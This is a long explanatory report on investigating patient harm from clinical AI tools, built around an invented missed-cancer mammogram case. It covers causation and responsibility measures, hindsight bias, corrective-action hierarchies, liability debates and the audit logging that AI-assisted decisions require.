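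Some American states soften the rule by allowing claims for loss of chance, in which the injury is the reduced chance of a good outcome. On the assumed figures, the woman lost a 50% chance of doing better because of the missed diagnosis, and she could claim for that loss even though nobody can prove that she would have done better. English law is stricter. In Gregg v Scott (2005), the House of Lords rejected such a claim from a man whose chance of a cure had fallen from 42% to 25% after a doctor mistook a cancerous lump for a harmless one.

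A learning review does not have to meet either standard. If there is a 0.34 chance that showing the tool's result first led to serious harm, a hospital can reasonably stop showing it first, because the change is inexpensive and thousands of women will go through the same system.

### Cases where the but-for test misleads

If the radiologist would have missed the cancer even without the AI's advice, the advice was not a but-for cause of the error, and investigators should say so. They should still examine the tool, because it failed as a barrier to the error.

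The but-for test gives a strange answer when two causes were each enough to produce the error. Suppose that a colleague had glanced at the mammogram and left a note saying "looks benign", and that either the note or the AI tool would have persuaded the radiologist. The radiologist would still have made the error with only one of them, so by this test neither was a cause, and the mistake had no outside cause.

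The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that avoids this result. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, sets out an early version. An event causes an outcome if both happened and the outcome would depend on the event under some change to the other circumstances. The event must also be enough to restore the outcome under that change, and the definition excludes irrelevant details. In the example, if the colleague had never written the note, the error would depend on the tool, so the tool counts as a cause. The note also counts as a cause by the same reasoning.

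The order of events also matters. Chockler and Halpern describe Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a model that records only who threw, both are causes. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy is a cause. Similarly, if the colleague's note arrived after the radiologist had signed the report, the tool was a cause and the note was not. An investigator needs accurate times for the note and the signing to know which came first.

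This definition handles redundant causes better than the but-for test, but it requires investigators to know how the radiologist would have reacted in each imagined situation, which is usually what they are trying to find out. The result also depends on which facts they include in the model, as the rock example shows.

When a pharmacist sees no warning and dispenses two drugs that interact, investigators may struggle to tell whether the missing warning was a cause of the harm. Many other absent things would also have prevented it, such as a second pharmacist or a telephone call from the doctor. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that takes account of what is normal or typical. If the software normally warns about this pair of drugs, the missing warning is a good candidate for a cause. If the software was not designed to cover them,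 the better candidate is the pharmacist's belief that it did, and investigators would ask where that belief came from.

The choice of comparison affects the answer even more when the tool gave no warning. A correct warning might have been almost certain to prevent the error. Removing the software might have been less likely to prevent it, since pharmacists also overlook interactions when they check by hand.

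When a clinician overrides a correct alert, the override can be a cause of harm under the but-for test. For example, if a doctor had acted on a sepsis alert instead of overriding it, treatment would have started hours earlier. The alert itself did not cause the delay, because the doctor would have done the same thing without it. However, the tool's earlier false alarms may have caused the doctor to ignore it. Investigators can apply the test again by asking whether the doctor would have responded if most earlier alerts had been genuine.

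### Measuring each party's contribution

The but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definition both give a yes-or-no answer. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter's degree of responsibility is 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. In an 11–0 win, five others would have to switch first, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the note and tool example, investigators would have to remove one before the other became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2.

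The degree of responsibility is easy to calculate but can mislead. If a second colleague adds another reassuring note, the degree for each of the three reassurances drops to 1/3, even though the tool is just as persuasive. The degree also does not reflect how strong each influence was, so a faint pencil mark and a large "benign" on the screen would count equally if either alone was sufficient.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) identifies another gap, which a variation on the mammogram case illustrates. Suppose the radiologist could have prevented the error only with the help of either the IT department or the archive manager, and those two could not have prevented it without the radiologist. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all three, even though every solution requires the radiologist. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory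 that averages what each participant adds across every order in which the participants could join. It would give the radiologist 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each.

That result is mathematically sounder, but it would be a poor basis for choosing remedies. The radiologist gets the largest number because they are involved in every case, as the last person in a process nearly always is. A hospital might still protect more patients by fixing the archive.

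Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone could have expected given what they knew. In their example, a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that kills them. If the doctor did not know about the side effect, the degree of blame is zero, but a lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known. In the mammogram case, the radiologist had never received the manufacturer's warning about the new version. Investigators could get three different answers by calculating blame from what the radiologist knew, what the hospital should have told them, or what everyone knows now.

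The formula also gives very small values for rare errors. In the English screening data, radiologists could expect to see a cancer that the AI had missed in about 1 in 125 mammograms. If a radiologist relied on that figure alone, the expected responsibility for a missed cancer would be at most about 0.008 for any single report. That value is small because the tool rarely misses a cancer, and it doesn't measure how careful the radiologist was. Chockler and Halpern caution that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which matter for moral judgments.

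### The human share of a decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, take another approach. They consider the 1/(*k* + 1) measure unsuitable for people and machines that make decisions jointly, because it assumes fixed, known actions and ignores chance. Their measure uses entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a result:

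human share = H(decision | tool's output) ÷ H(decision)

The human share is the uncertainty about the decision that remains after the tool's output is known, divided by the uncertainty before anyone sees the output. The share is 0 if the output reveals exactly what the clinician will do and 1 if it reveals nothing about the decision.

Suppose a tool flags half of a set of test images and a radiologist agrees with it 90% of the time, whichever label it gives. The human share is then about 0.47. If the radiologist agrees 99% of the time, the share drops to 0.08. Douer and Meyer show that the share should fall as the tool becomes better than the human at telling cases apart. In their weapons example, it fell below 0.2 when the tool was more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee the human much influence.

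This can help a hospital decide whether its radiologists are still a meaningful check, but it cannot explain one missed cancer because it is an average over many decisions. It also assumes that the tool and its users behave consistently over time, but in the invented case the tool had changed six weeks earlier. Because it counts agreement with the tool as influence from it, it would give a low human share to a radiologist who ignored the tool but usually reached the same answer.

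The 2023 paper therefore proposes two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. Investigators compare the probabilities a rational person would reach from the human's information alone, from the tool's alone, and from both. If the probability of cancer is 30% based on the image alone, 2% based on the tool alone, and 10% based on both, the combined probability is closer to the tool's, so the human share is below one half.

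The 30% is hard to determine after 14 months unless the radiologist recorded a first opinion before seeing the advice. Douer and Meyer also assume that people combine information perfectly, which experiments on automation bias contradict. Their measure therefore shows how much influence the tool should have had, but an investigator also wants to know how much it did have.

Their other measure estimates how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew, by comparing its expected value with that of the best available action. This is useful for an overridden sepsis alert, because the value of responding depends on the consequences as well as the probability that the alert is genuine. If that probability is 12%, as in the external validation of the sepsis tool, checking the patient is the better choice when a missed case is more than about seven times as bad as a needless check, which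 is probably true because sepsis can kill. On a busy ward, however, a needless check also takes time from other patients, and investigators would have to account for this.

Clinicians' own sense of responsibility is a poor substitute for these measures. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), people did not base their sense of responsibility mainly on how much they had actually contributed.

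For most hospital reviews, a plain statement of what each party could have changed will be more useful than a number. The formulas help mainly because investigators must state their comparison and assumptions to use them.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

Every causal test depends on judgments such as how visible the cancer was and how easily the radiologist could have noticed the tool's mistake. Investigators who know that the patient had cancer and that the tool was wrong are prone to outcome bias and to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened.

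*Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on hindsight bias, which appears in many settings, including accident investigation. Outcome bias also has a long record in medicine, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* revisits Baron and Hershey's well-known 1988 experiment on medical decisions.

In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues asked 191 Dutch doctors to rate the care in four written cases. The care was the same for every doctor, but the researchers randomly varied whether they said that the patient had done well, said that the patient had done badly, or said nothing about the result. The table gives the percentage of doctors who judged the care adequate.

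| Case | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Doctors who learned of a bad outcome also thought it had been more likely. For the abdominal pain case, they put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among those who did not know the result. Experience did not protect doctors from this bias. A fourth case, a headache with excellent care, showed no such effects. Judgments of middling care may be the most vulnerable to the bias, and a hurried mammogram reading that skipped one comparison is probably middling care.

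Knowing how a patient fared can also influence supervisors' judgments. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions out of 10. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, close to the pass mark.

To test whether the severity of harm affects how people judge an incident, Lea and colleagues showed 212 people, including patient safety experts, three incidents with the investigators' findings and varied only the harm to the patient. On a five-point scale, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. They chose punitive recommendations 67 times after a death and 42 times after little or no harm. The shift in ratings was modest, and smaller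 among experts, but the share of experts who chose at least one punitive recommendation rose from about 15% to 24%.

Participants rated all the incidents as highly avoidable, about 4 out of 5, regardless of the harm to the patient. Knowing that something had gone wrong may have been enough to make the incident look avoidable. These experiments varied the patient's outcome but not whether the reviewer knew the AI's advice was wrong, so the size of the bias in reviews of AI incidents is uncertain.

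### Blinded re-reading

Warning investigators about these biases is unlikely to be enough. Lea and colleagues list the belief that awareness alone overcomes bias as a common misconception. It is better to have people who do not know the outcome repeat the decision.

In the mammogram case, the hospital could place the woman's images in an ordinary reading list and give the list to outside radiologists. It could randomly assign each radiologist to read her images with no AI result, with the original "benign" result, or with a "suspicious" result. Each radiologist should see her images only once, since they might remember them. All groups should have the same access to her earlier mammogram that the original radiologist had.

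Investigators could ask other competent radiologists to read the actual image with the AI's advice, with correct advice and with no advice, and compare how often they make the same error. They would then not have to assume that the image was as hard to read as those in a published experiment. If three of ten radiologists missed the cancer unaided and six of ten missed it after seeing "benign", the probability of necessity compared with no advice would be at least 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. This means there would be at least a 50% chance that a radiologist who missed the cancer after seeing "benign" would have found it without the advice.

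Ten readers in each group would give only a rough answer. Three misses out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the hospital should not treat 0.5 as precise. Extreme results would still be informative. If nine of ten unaided radiologists found the cancer, investigators would have good reason to suspect the advice or the working conditions, whereas if only one did, the image would explain most of the error.

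Re-readers also know they are being tested, which may make them more careful than usual. A list full of cancers would make this worse, so most of the images should be normal. The re-readers also won't have twice the usual workload unless the hospital recreates it. Without that pressure, the test estimates how the advice affects a rested radiologist and may understate its effect on the radiologist in this case.

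When there are too few radiologists for a re-reading, reviewers can work in stages. One person summarizes what the radiologist could see and knew at the time, leaving out the diagnosis. The reviewers write down what they would have done and how reasonable each option was, and only then learn the outcome. They may then revise their opinion, but the report should include both versions.

Plaum and colleagues recommend reviewing cases regardless of outcome, because poor care that happens to end well otherwise goes unnoticed. For the mammogram, investigators could sample that week's other readings where the radiologist agreed with the AI's "benign" result and no cancer appeared.

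## From causes to corrective action and accountability

After testing the causes, investigators have to find out who can change each one, because the radiologist cannot redesign the display and the manufacturer cannot shorten the reading list. Some of the people who could prevent a similar missed cancer may not know about this case.

### Tracing causes outward

In the invented case, investigators can start from the radiologist's agreement with "benign" and trace the causes back beyond the reading room. The radiologist saw the result before examining the images because someone had set up the viewer to show it first. If the software lets the hospital choose the order, the department can change the setting itself. If the manufacturer fixed the order, the cause lies partly in purchasing, and investigators would ask why the hospital bought a tool it could not configure and whether any radiologist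 tried it before the purchase.

The double workload came from a rota that the service manager wrote without cover for sickness. The manager may have had no spare radiologists, in which case the people who set the budget have to act. The wrong label traces back to the manufacturer, which knew that the new version was weaker on this kind of cancer but released it anyway, perhaps because it was better on others. The regulator is also involved, because it decides how much evidence a company needs before it changes a device already in use.

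Causes further from the patient tend to affect more people, but the hospital has less power over them. A review team can assign tasks only to hospital staff, so it can easily stop at causes within the hospital. When an action falls to the manufacturer, someone at the hospital must therefore send the request, follow up and decide what to do if no answer comes. RCA2 recommends making one individual, not a committee, responsible for each action.

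Separating different kinds of responsibility also helps. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of AI in hospitals, lists four that people often conflate: legal liability, the clinician's duty to review the AI's output, the hospital's duty to oversee the tool, and the vendor's duties of accuracy and openness. In one study it covers, responsibility for 12 missed cases of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) remained unclear, although diagnosing the condition was the radiologists' job.

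### The action hierarchy

RCA2's action hierarchy, which its panel adapted from the VA, sorts remedies into three levels by how little they depend on people's memory.

| Level | Kinds of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Physical changes, forcing functions (designs that make the wrong action impossible), simpler processes, standard equipment | Tubing that fits only the correct connector |
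| Intermediate | Software changes, lighter workloads, checklists, independent repetition of a task, simulation training with refreshers | Two nurses each calculate a high-risk dose separately |
| Weaker | Double checks, warnings, new policies, ordinary training | One nurse calculates a dose and another reviews the calculation |

Each review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. Weaker actions, such as training staff to use a new system, may also be necessary but are unlikely to be enough alone.

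A nurse who calculates the dose separately cannot be swayed by a colleague's answer, whereas a nurse who reviews the colleague's calculation starts from that answer. A radiologist who reads the AI's "benign" result before examining the image is in the same weaker position as the reviewing nurse.

### Where common AI remedies fall

Retraining is the usual response to an incident and one of the weakest. Qazi and colleagues found that wrong advice still misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Simulation training, in which radiologists regularly read cases that include wrong suggestions, would rank as an intermediate-strength response, though a hospital would have to keep it going for years.

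A rule that clinicians must "review every output" combines two weak corrective actions, a policy and a double check. It also places blame for the next mistake on the clinician, who will have broken the rule by missing it.

Changing a threshold is a software change, which ranks as intermediate, but it reduces one kind of error by increasing another. Suppose the hospital lowered its threshold from 30 to 20. If 400 of every 10,000 images score between 20 and 30, and four of those show cancer, radiologists would see 99 false alarms for each extra cancer flagged and might soon learn to ignore the new alerts. The change would not have helped the woman if the tool had scored her image 2.

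Hiding the AI's advice until the radiologist has read the images can rank at any level of strength as a corrective action, depending on how the hospital does it. A memo asking radiologists to look first is weak. A viewer that withholds the result until the radiologist records an opinion is a forcing function, which ranks as stronger. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI also helped as a second opinion, which suggests that a hospital can delay the advice without losing the benefit. But that trial did not test mammography, and radiologists in a hurry could enter a token opinion to reveal the answer. Recording an opinion also takes time, and ten extra seconds for each of 100 mammograms would add about 17 minutes to a list that was already too long.

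Withdrawing the tool prevents it from misleading anyone, but also removes any benefit it provided. If the hospital's tool were as useful as the one in the Swedish MASAI trial, withdrawing it would mean finding about 14 fewer cancers in every 10,000 women. In the invented case, going back to the previous version is a better remedy because only the new version was weak on this kind of cancer.

The hierarchy ranks corrective actions by how reliably they take effect. A reliable action can still address the wrong cause or harm other patients, so the hierarchy alone is not enough to choose a remedy.

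### Causes, owners and actions in the mammogram case

The table completes the invented case. The levels follow RCA2's categories.

| Cause | Owner | Action | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed "benign" before the radiologist had examined the images. | Head of breast imaging | Withhold the result until the radiologist records an opinion. | Stronger |
| The new version was weaker on this kind of cancer. | Medical director | Return to the previous version until the manufacturer corrects the fault. | Intermediate |
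| The manufacturer's warning reached only the IT department. | Head of IT | Block any update until a named radiologist has read the notes and approved it in the system. | Stronger |
| Nobody compared the tool's results with later diagnoses. | Quality manager | Produce an automatic monthly comparison for each version and share it with other hospitals. | Intermediate |
| The radiologist had twice the usual list. | Service manager | Cap the number of images per session and send the excess elsewhere. | Intermediate |
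| Earlier images took minutes to load. | Head of IT | Move them to the new system and open them automatically. | Stronger |
| The manufacturer released a version with a known weakness. | Contracts manager, who must obtain the manufacturer's answer | Request a correction, and report the case to the regulator. | Depends on the correction |

RCA2 also requires a measure for each action. For the archive, a useful measure would be how often radiologists open the earlier images on busy days, when they used to skip them. Counting the radiologists who attended training would show only that the training took place.

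The hospital also has to consider other women whose images the new version labelled "benign". If it screens 10,000 women a year, it will have screened nearly 13,000 between installing the version and discovering this cancer. Radiologists could not quickly re-read all their images. The hospital could run the previous version on the stored images and have radiologists re-read those where the two versions disagree, starting with the women screened longest ago. This would not prevent future errors, so it falls outside the hierarchy, but it may be the most urgent action.

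Several of these owners need a way to hear about problems. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), some American health systems now let staff flag AI-related events and collect the reports centrally.

### Just culture and the substitution test

The radiologist owns none of the corrective actions, because each one changes a condition rather than a person. The hospital may still have to decide how to treat the radiologist. Many employers follow a just culture, in which the response depends on the choices someone made rather than how badly the patient fared. In a well-known version by the safety consultant David Marx, the employer consoles someone who made a slip, coaches someone who drifted into a risky habit without seeing the danger, and disciplines only someone who knowingly ignored a serious, unjustifiable risk.

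The substitution test, which James Reason popularised, helps managers to tell these apart. They ask whether a colleague with similar training and experience would have acted differently in the same circumstances. If not, blaming the individual makes little sense. NHS England's just culture guide includes a version of the test. It also covers whether the person intended harm, was ill, or departed from a workable procedure. In the mammogram case, the rule about comparing earlier images was probably not workable, because colleagues often skipped the comparison on busy days.

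Automation bias makes the substitution test harder to apply, because colleagues who don't notice the bias in themselves are poor judges of how they would have behaved. Having them re-read the case blinded, with "benign" on the screen, is a much fairer test than discussing it.

In the mammography experiments, even experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images on which the tool was wrong, so such a re-reading might find that most peers would also have deferred to the tool. In that case, the cause lies in the system that presented the advice, and replacing the radiologist would not remove it.

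Nobody has set the percentage of colleagues who must be likely to make the same error for a clinician to pass the test. If four of ten colleagues would have missed the cancer, the other six show that a radiologist could have resisted the AI's advice, but not that this one was careless. A display that misleads four in ten competent radiologists would also be dangerous enough to change.

The test can also excuse too much. If everyone in a department signed reports without opening the images, a substitute would probably do the same, yet the practice would be indefensible. Responsibility would then extend to the managers who tolerated it or set workloads that made it necessary. By contrast, a radiologist who agrees with the tool far more often than colleagues do may need coaching, especially after long use of software that was usually right.

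Managers should apply the same test to the person in IT who received the manufacturer's warning. If that person handles dozens of supplier notices a week and has no clinical training, almost any substitute would have filed the warning too.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

A learning review does not decide compensation, but the woman can still seek it in court. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) warns that clinicians may absorb legal liability for an AI tool's mistakes, as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat. The clinician makes the final decision but has little control over how the tool reaches its advice. The paper compares this to driving a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do much. Lawton, who leads clinical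 AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares a competing interest because of this potential liability.

The warning is based on the practicalities of suing in England. A patient who sues over a clinician's negligence needs less evidence than one who sues a manufacturer, and the hospital, as employer, can pay. However, the hospital is liable for its employee only if the employee is found to be at fault. The patient can also sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor staff training.

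To sue the manufacturer, the patient has to identify and prove a defect in the software, which is slow and expensive. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also predates modern software. A program supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product, and courts judge defects as of the date of supply, so later updates are not relevant. In the mammogram case, the weaker version arrived as an update, so the woman could struggle to use the Act even if she proved that it was worse. A clinician found liable can ask the manufacturer to contribute to the damages, but the manufacturer's contract may exclude this.

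Lawton and colleagues want reform of product liability, and the EU has moved in that direction. Its new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including standalone software.

They would also redesign the tools to predict the results of each option or highlight relevant data instead of recommending a treatment, leaving the clinician and patient to decide. They think clinicians would more readily accept liability for decisions they had really made. They may be right about treatment, but the evidence from diagnosis is less encouraging. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the tool misled readers even though it only marked suspicious regions and made no recommendation.

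### The American dispute

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI, each with distinct duties to prevent harm (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports the AMA's principle that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent or reduce the harm. In the invented case, this would give much the same result as the table of owners, because the manufacturer could best prevent the software weakness and the hospital could best prevent the lost warning.

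Contracts can undo such a division. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which make one party cover another's losses. A hospital that has agreed to indemnify a vendor could pay for a fault in the vendor's software. Terms that leave all decisions to the doctor have a similar effect. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

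In November, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organisation requires physicians to use a particular tool, the AMA would hold that organisation or the vendor responsible for the resulting errors.

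The protection would depend heavily on what "as intended" means. If the manufacturer's instructions tell radiologists to reach their own conclusion before relying on the tool, a radiologist who deferred to it has not followed them. Because the manufacturer would write the instructions, it could strongly influence when the physician loses protection. Lawmakers would have to specify whether intended use includes how people predictably behave when using the tool.

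Neither hospitals nor manufacturers are eager to take on physicians' share of the responsibility. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor their systems' performance, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told a *Newsweek* conference that there was a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents. Anderson said healthcare providers remain liable in most states. In one sign of change, Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained its own malpractice insurance.

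### The case for keeping the clinician responsible

Most legal experts still treat AI as a tool, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. On this view, a physician who carelessly follows a flawed recommendation is in the same position as one who misreads a laboratory test. The clinician has information about the patient that the software lacks and is often the last person able to stop a mistake. Fully protecting clinicians from liability could weaken their reason to check the software's recommendations.

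Patients also have an interest in this rule because, as Lawton and colleagues acknowledge, a negligence claim is easier to establish than a claim against the software company. If lawmakers shielded physicians without making product claims easier, the woman in the invented case might have nobody she could realistically sue. Reform would serve her better if it made product claims easier before reducing physicians' liability.

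Clinicians may face liability whether they follow an AI tool's advice or reject it. As tools become more accurate, courts may expect physicians to use them, and a physician who ignores correct advice could then be negligent. This gives physicians a legal reason to defer to the software against their own judgment.

The argument for clinician responsibility is weakest when no clinician sees the advice before it takes effect. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* proposes strict product liability for AI that changes a prescription or adjusts a device without meaningful human review. The patient would not have to prove negligence, and the developer, the hospital and others could divide the cost afterwards. The AI cannot pay, at least in England and Wales, where Browne Jacobson notes that it has no legal personality.

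Respondents to the UK National Commission's call for evidence disagreed about whether liability should fall on the professional, the healthcare provider or the manufacturer. According to the MHRA, however, between 77% and 88% of each main group thought the legal framework was insufficient or had gaps, and 75% of patients and members of the public called it unfit for AI. The respondents were volunteers, so these figures do not measure national opinion. Many respondents also wanted clinical judgment to remain with humans, which is compatible with sharing liability more widely.

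### Whom people blame

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes research in which people held hospitals more responsible for an adverse event involving AI, and were more likely to take legal action, than for the same event involving only a human doctor. The effect was smaller when the researchers told participants that doctors worked interactively with the AI.

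Agreeing with the AI may be legally safer for a doctor than disagreeing with it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave participants a written case about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

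| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 |

When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the recommendation similarly. The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely on medical experts, not juries.

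Part of the gap in the table reflects the treatment, since a doctor who rejected standard advice gave a nonstandard dose. But American participants rated a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose on the AI's advice higher (5.16) than one who gave it against the AI's advice. The AI's advice seems to have made an unusual decision look more reasonable. German members of the public did not make this distinction.

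Participants considered a treatment decision and had to assume that it had caused the harm, so the study does not show how a jury would view a radiologist who agreed with an AI tool's incorrect "benign" result. It does suggest that the law may favour clinicians who agree with the tool, while hospitals tell their staff to be sceptical of it.

These results also affect what hospitals say after an incident, because a hospital that expects more blame when AI is involved has a reason to leave the tool out of its explanation to the patient, or to overstate how actively the radiologist used it. In the invented case, the hospital should tell the woman that, according to the records, the radiologist had the image open for 71 seconds with "benign" on the screen.

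### Learning and litigation

Investigators want radiologists to say when they probably relied on the AI, but a claimant's lawyer would want to use that admission in court. Legal systems handle this conflict by protecting some evidence.

In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organisation, but not the original medical records. The woman's lawyer could therefore still obtain the mammogram, the report and the tool's log, but the team's discussion of them could stay confidential. Florida's constitution, however, gives patients access to records of adverse incidents, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the federal law did not override that right.

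An English hospital's own review has much less protection. A document is generally exempt from disclosure in litigation only if the hospital prepared it mainly for legal proceedings or to obtain legal advice, which is not the purpose of a learning review. Hospitals also share their findings with patients and families. They should therefore not promise secrecy to radiologists they interview for a local review.

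HSSIB can offer more protection. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, it must not disclose the material it collects during an investigation except in limited circumstances, such as a serious and continuing risk to patients. Its final reports are not admissible in most legal proceedings unless the High Court allows it. The hospital's own copies of its records remain available by the usual means, so the protection mainly covers what people tell HSSIB.

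Patients may see confidentiality in a root cause analysis as a way of hiding mistakes. Hospitals can reduce this concern by separating facts from opinions. The patient should know the facts, such as what the tool displayed, which version ran and when the radiologist signed. Staff can speak more freely about their doubts and habits if the law protects those conversations.

Investigators may still lack evidence that the manufacturer holds. The American protection covers healthcare providers and generally does not extend to a software company's analysis of its own product, so the company may be reluctant to share that analysis. Some vendors have also restricted what customers may say about their products. American rules now require developers of certified health records software to let users discuss its safety, but a separate AI tool may not be certified.

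A hospital has most influence over these terms before it buys. It can require the vendor to preserve old versions, run tests after an incident and allow the hospital to share the results with regulators and other customers. It can also make the vendor liable for inaction. Under the rules at the Shenzhen hospital described in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward*, a developer is liable for harm if it fails to correct a known error after proper notification. A similar clause would give the vendor a reason to act before a second patient is harmed, and would make the date of the first incident report important to both sides.

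## The records an investigation needs

A contract that obliges a vendor to hand over evidence is useful only if the evidence exists. Nobody can tell in advance which of a year's routine mammograms will be investigated, so someone has to record the necessary details every time the tool runs.

Those details follow from the questions investigators ask about any piece of AI advice. The table pairs each question with the record that would answer it. It also lists what the electronic health record (EHR) audit log holds, which is who opened or changed what, and when.

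| Question | Record that answers it | What the EHR audit log holds |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model receive? | The exact inputs, or copies that nobody can alter | Changes to the chart, which may let investigators rebuild some inputs |
| What did it return? | The raw score or text, and any label based on it | Nothing, unless the software saved the result in the chart |
| Which version ran? | Version, settings and thresholds | Nothing |
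| What did the screen display? | The content and the time it appeared | At most, that someone opened a certain page |
| Did the clinician see it? | No record proves this, but opening and closing times help | Opening times for some pages |
| What did the clinician think first? | An opinion entered before the advice appeared | Nothing |
| What did the clinician do? | Signed reports, orders and overrides | Most of it |
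| What happened to the patient? | Later tests and diagnoses, linked to the advice | No link between the advice and the result |

### What EHR audit logs already record

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the US certification programme for health records software. Under ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025), certified software must be unable to change, overwrite or delete its audit log entries, and able to detect whether someone has altered them. Only a limited set of users may switch the log off. ONC also requires synchronised clocks and enough detail to reconstruct the sequence of changes to a patient's chart.

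These are good standards, but they cover only people's use of the chart. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that audit logs do not capture the use of AI models. Suppose a patient with sepsis goes untreated for four hours. The audit log might show that a doctor opened the chart at 03:10 and ordered antibiotics at 07:20, but not what the risk score was at 03:10 or whether the software had calculated one. It would show even less about the mammogram, because radiologists usually read images in a separate viewer with its own log.

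### MedLog

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard format for logging medical AI. They modelled it on syslog, the protocol that computer networks use to send records of events to a central place. In MedLog, each use of a model creates one record with nine fields:

1. Header: the time, the server and an identifier for the event.
2. Model instance: the model and its version, with references to documents that describe it.
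3. User identity: the person or software that called the model.
4. Target identity: the patient, or another subject such as an insurance claim.
5. Inputs: the data, or identifiers that let someone retrieve them later.
6. Internal artifacts: intermediate material, such as confidence scores, heatmaps, retrieved documents and any reasoning the model wrote out.
7. Outputs: what the tool produced for clinicians or patients.
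8. Outcomes: clinical actions and results that someone can link to the output.
9. User feedback: ratings or comments.

The software builds the record from a series of messages. The first message, sent when the model starts, contains the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages carry the same identifier and add the output, outcome or feedback as each becomes available. In the mammogram case, a later message could add the diagnosis 14 months after the first one recorded the image.

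Because the first message goes out before the model answers, a crash leaves a record with no output. Investigators can then tell a tool that failed from one that found nothing, which they could not do from a blank screen. But a check that never started leaves no record, as could happen in the Veterans Affairs scenario where an overloaded server skips a rule check. Investigators would have to find the gap by comparing the log with a list of the patients the software should have checked.

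A hospital can keep compact records, which hold the core fields and suit organisation-wide monitoring, or detailed traces, which also include the internal artifacts. It might keep detailed traces for every case, a random sample, cases that meet some definition of high risk, or all cases in a period after each update. A hospital that kept them only for high-risk cases would probably have missed the woman's mammogram, because an image labelled "benign" looks routine. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy favours cases that people already recognise as unusual. Full tracing for three months after each update would have included her case, since the new version was six weeks old.

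MedLog could generate gigabytes to terabytes of data a day at each hospital. To save space, a record can point to data such as an archived image instead of copying it. But if someone later corrects a laboratory value or reprocesses an image, the pointer may lead to something the model never received. Noori and colleagues suggest computing each reference from the content itself, so that an altered file no longer matches its reference.

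The version field is reliable only if the vendor labels every update. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a vendor can update a model silently, in which case the log would show the same version name before and after the change.

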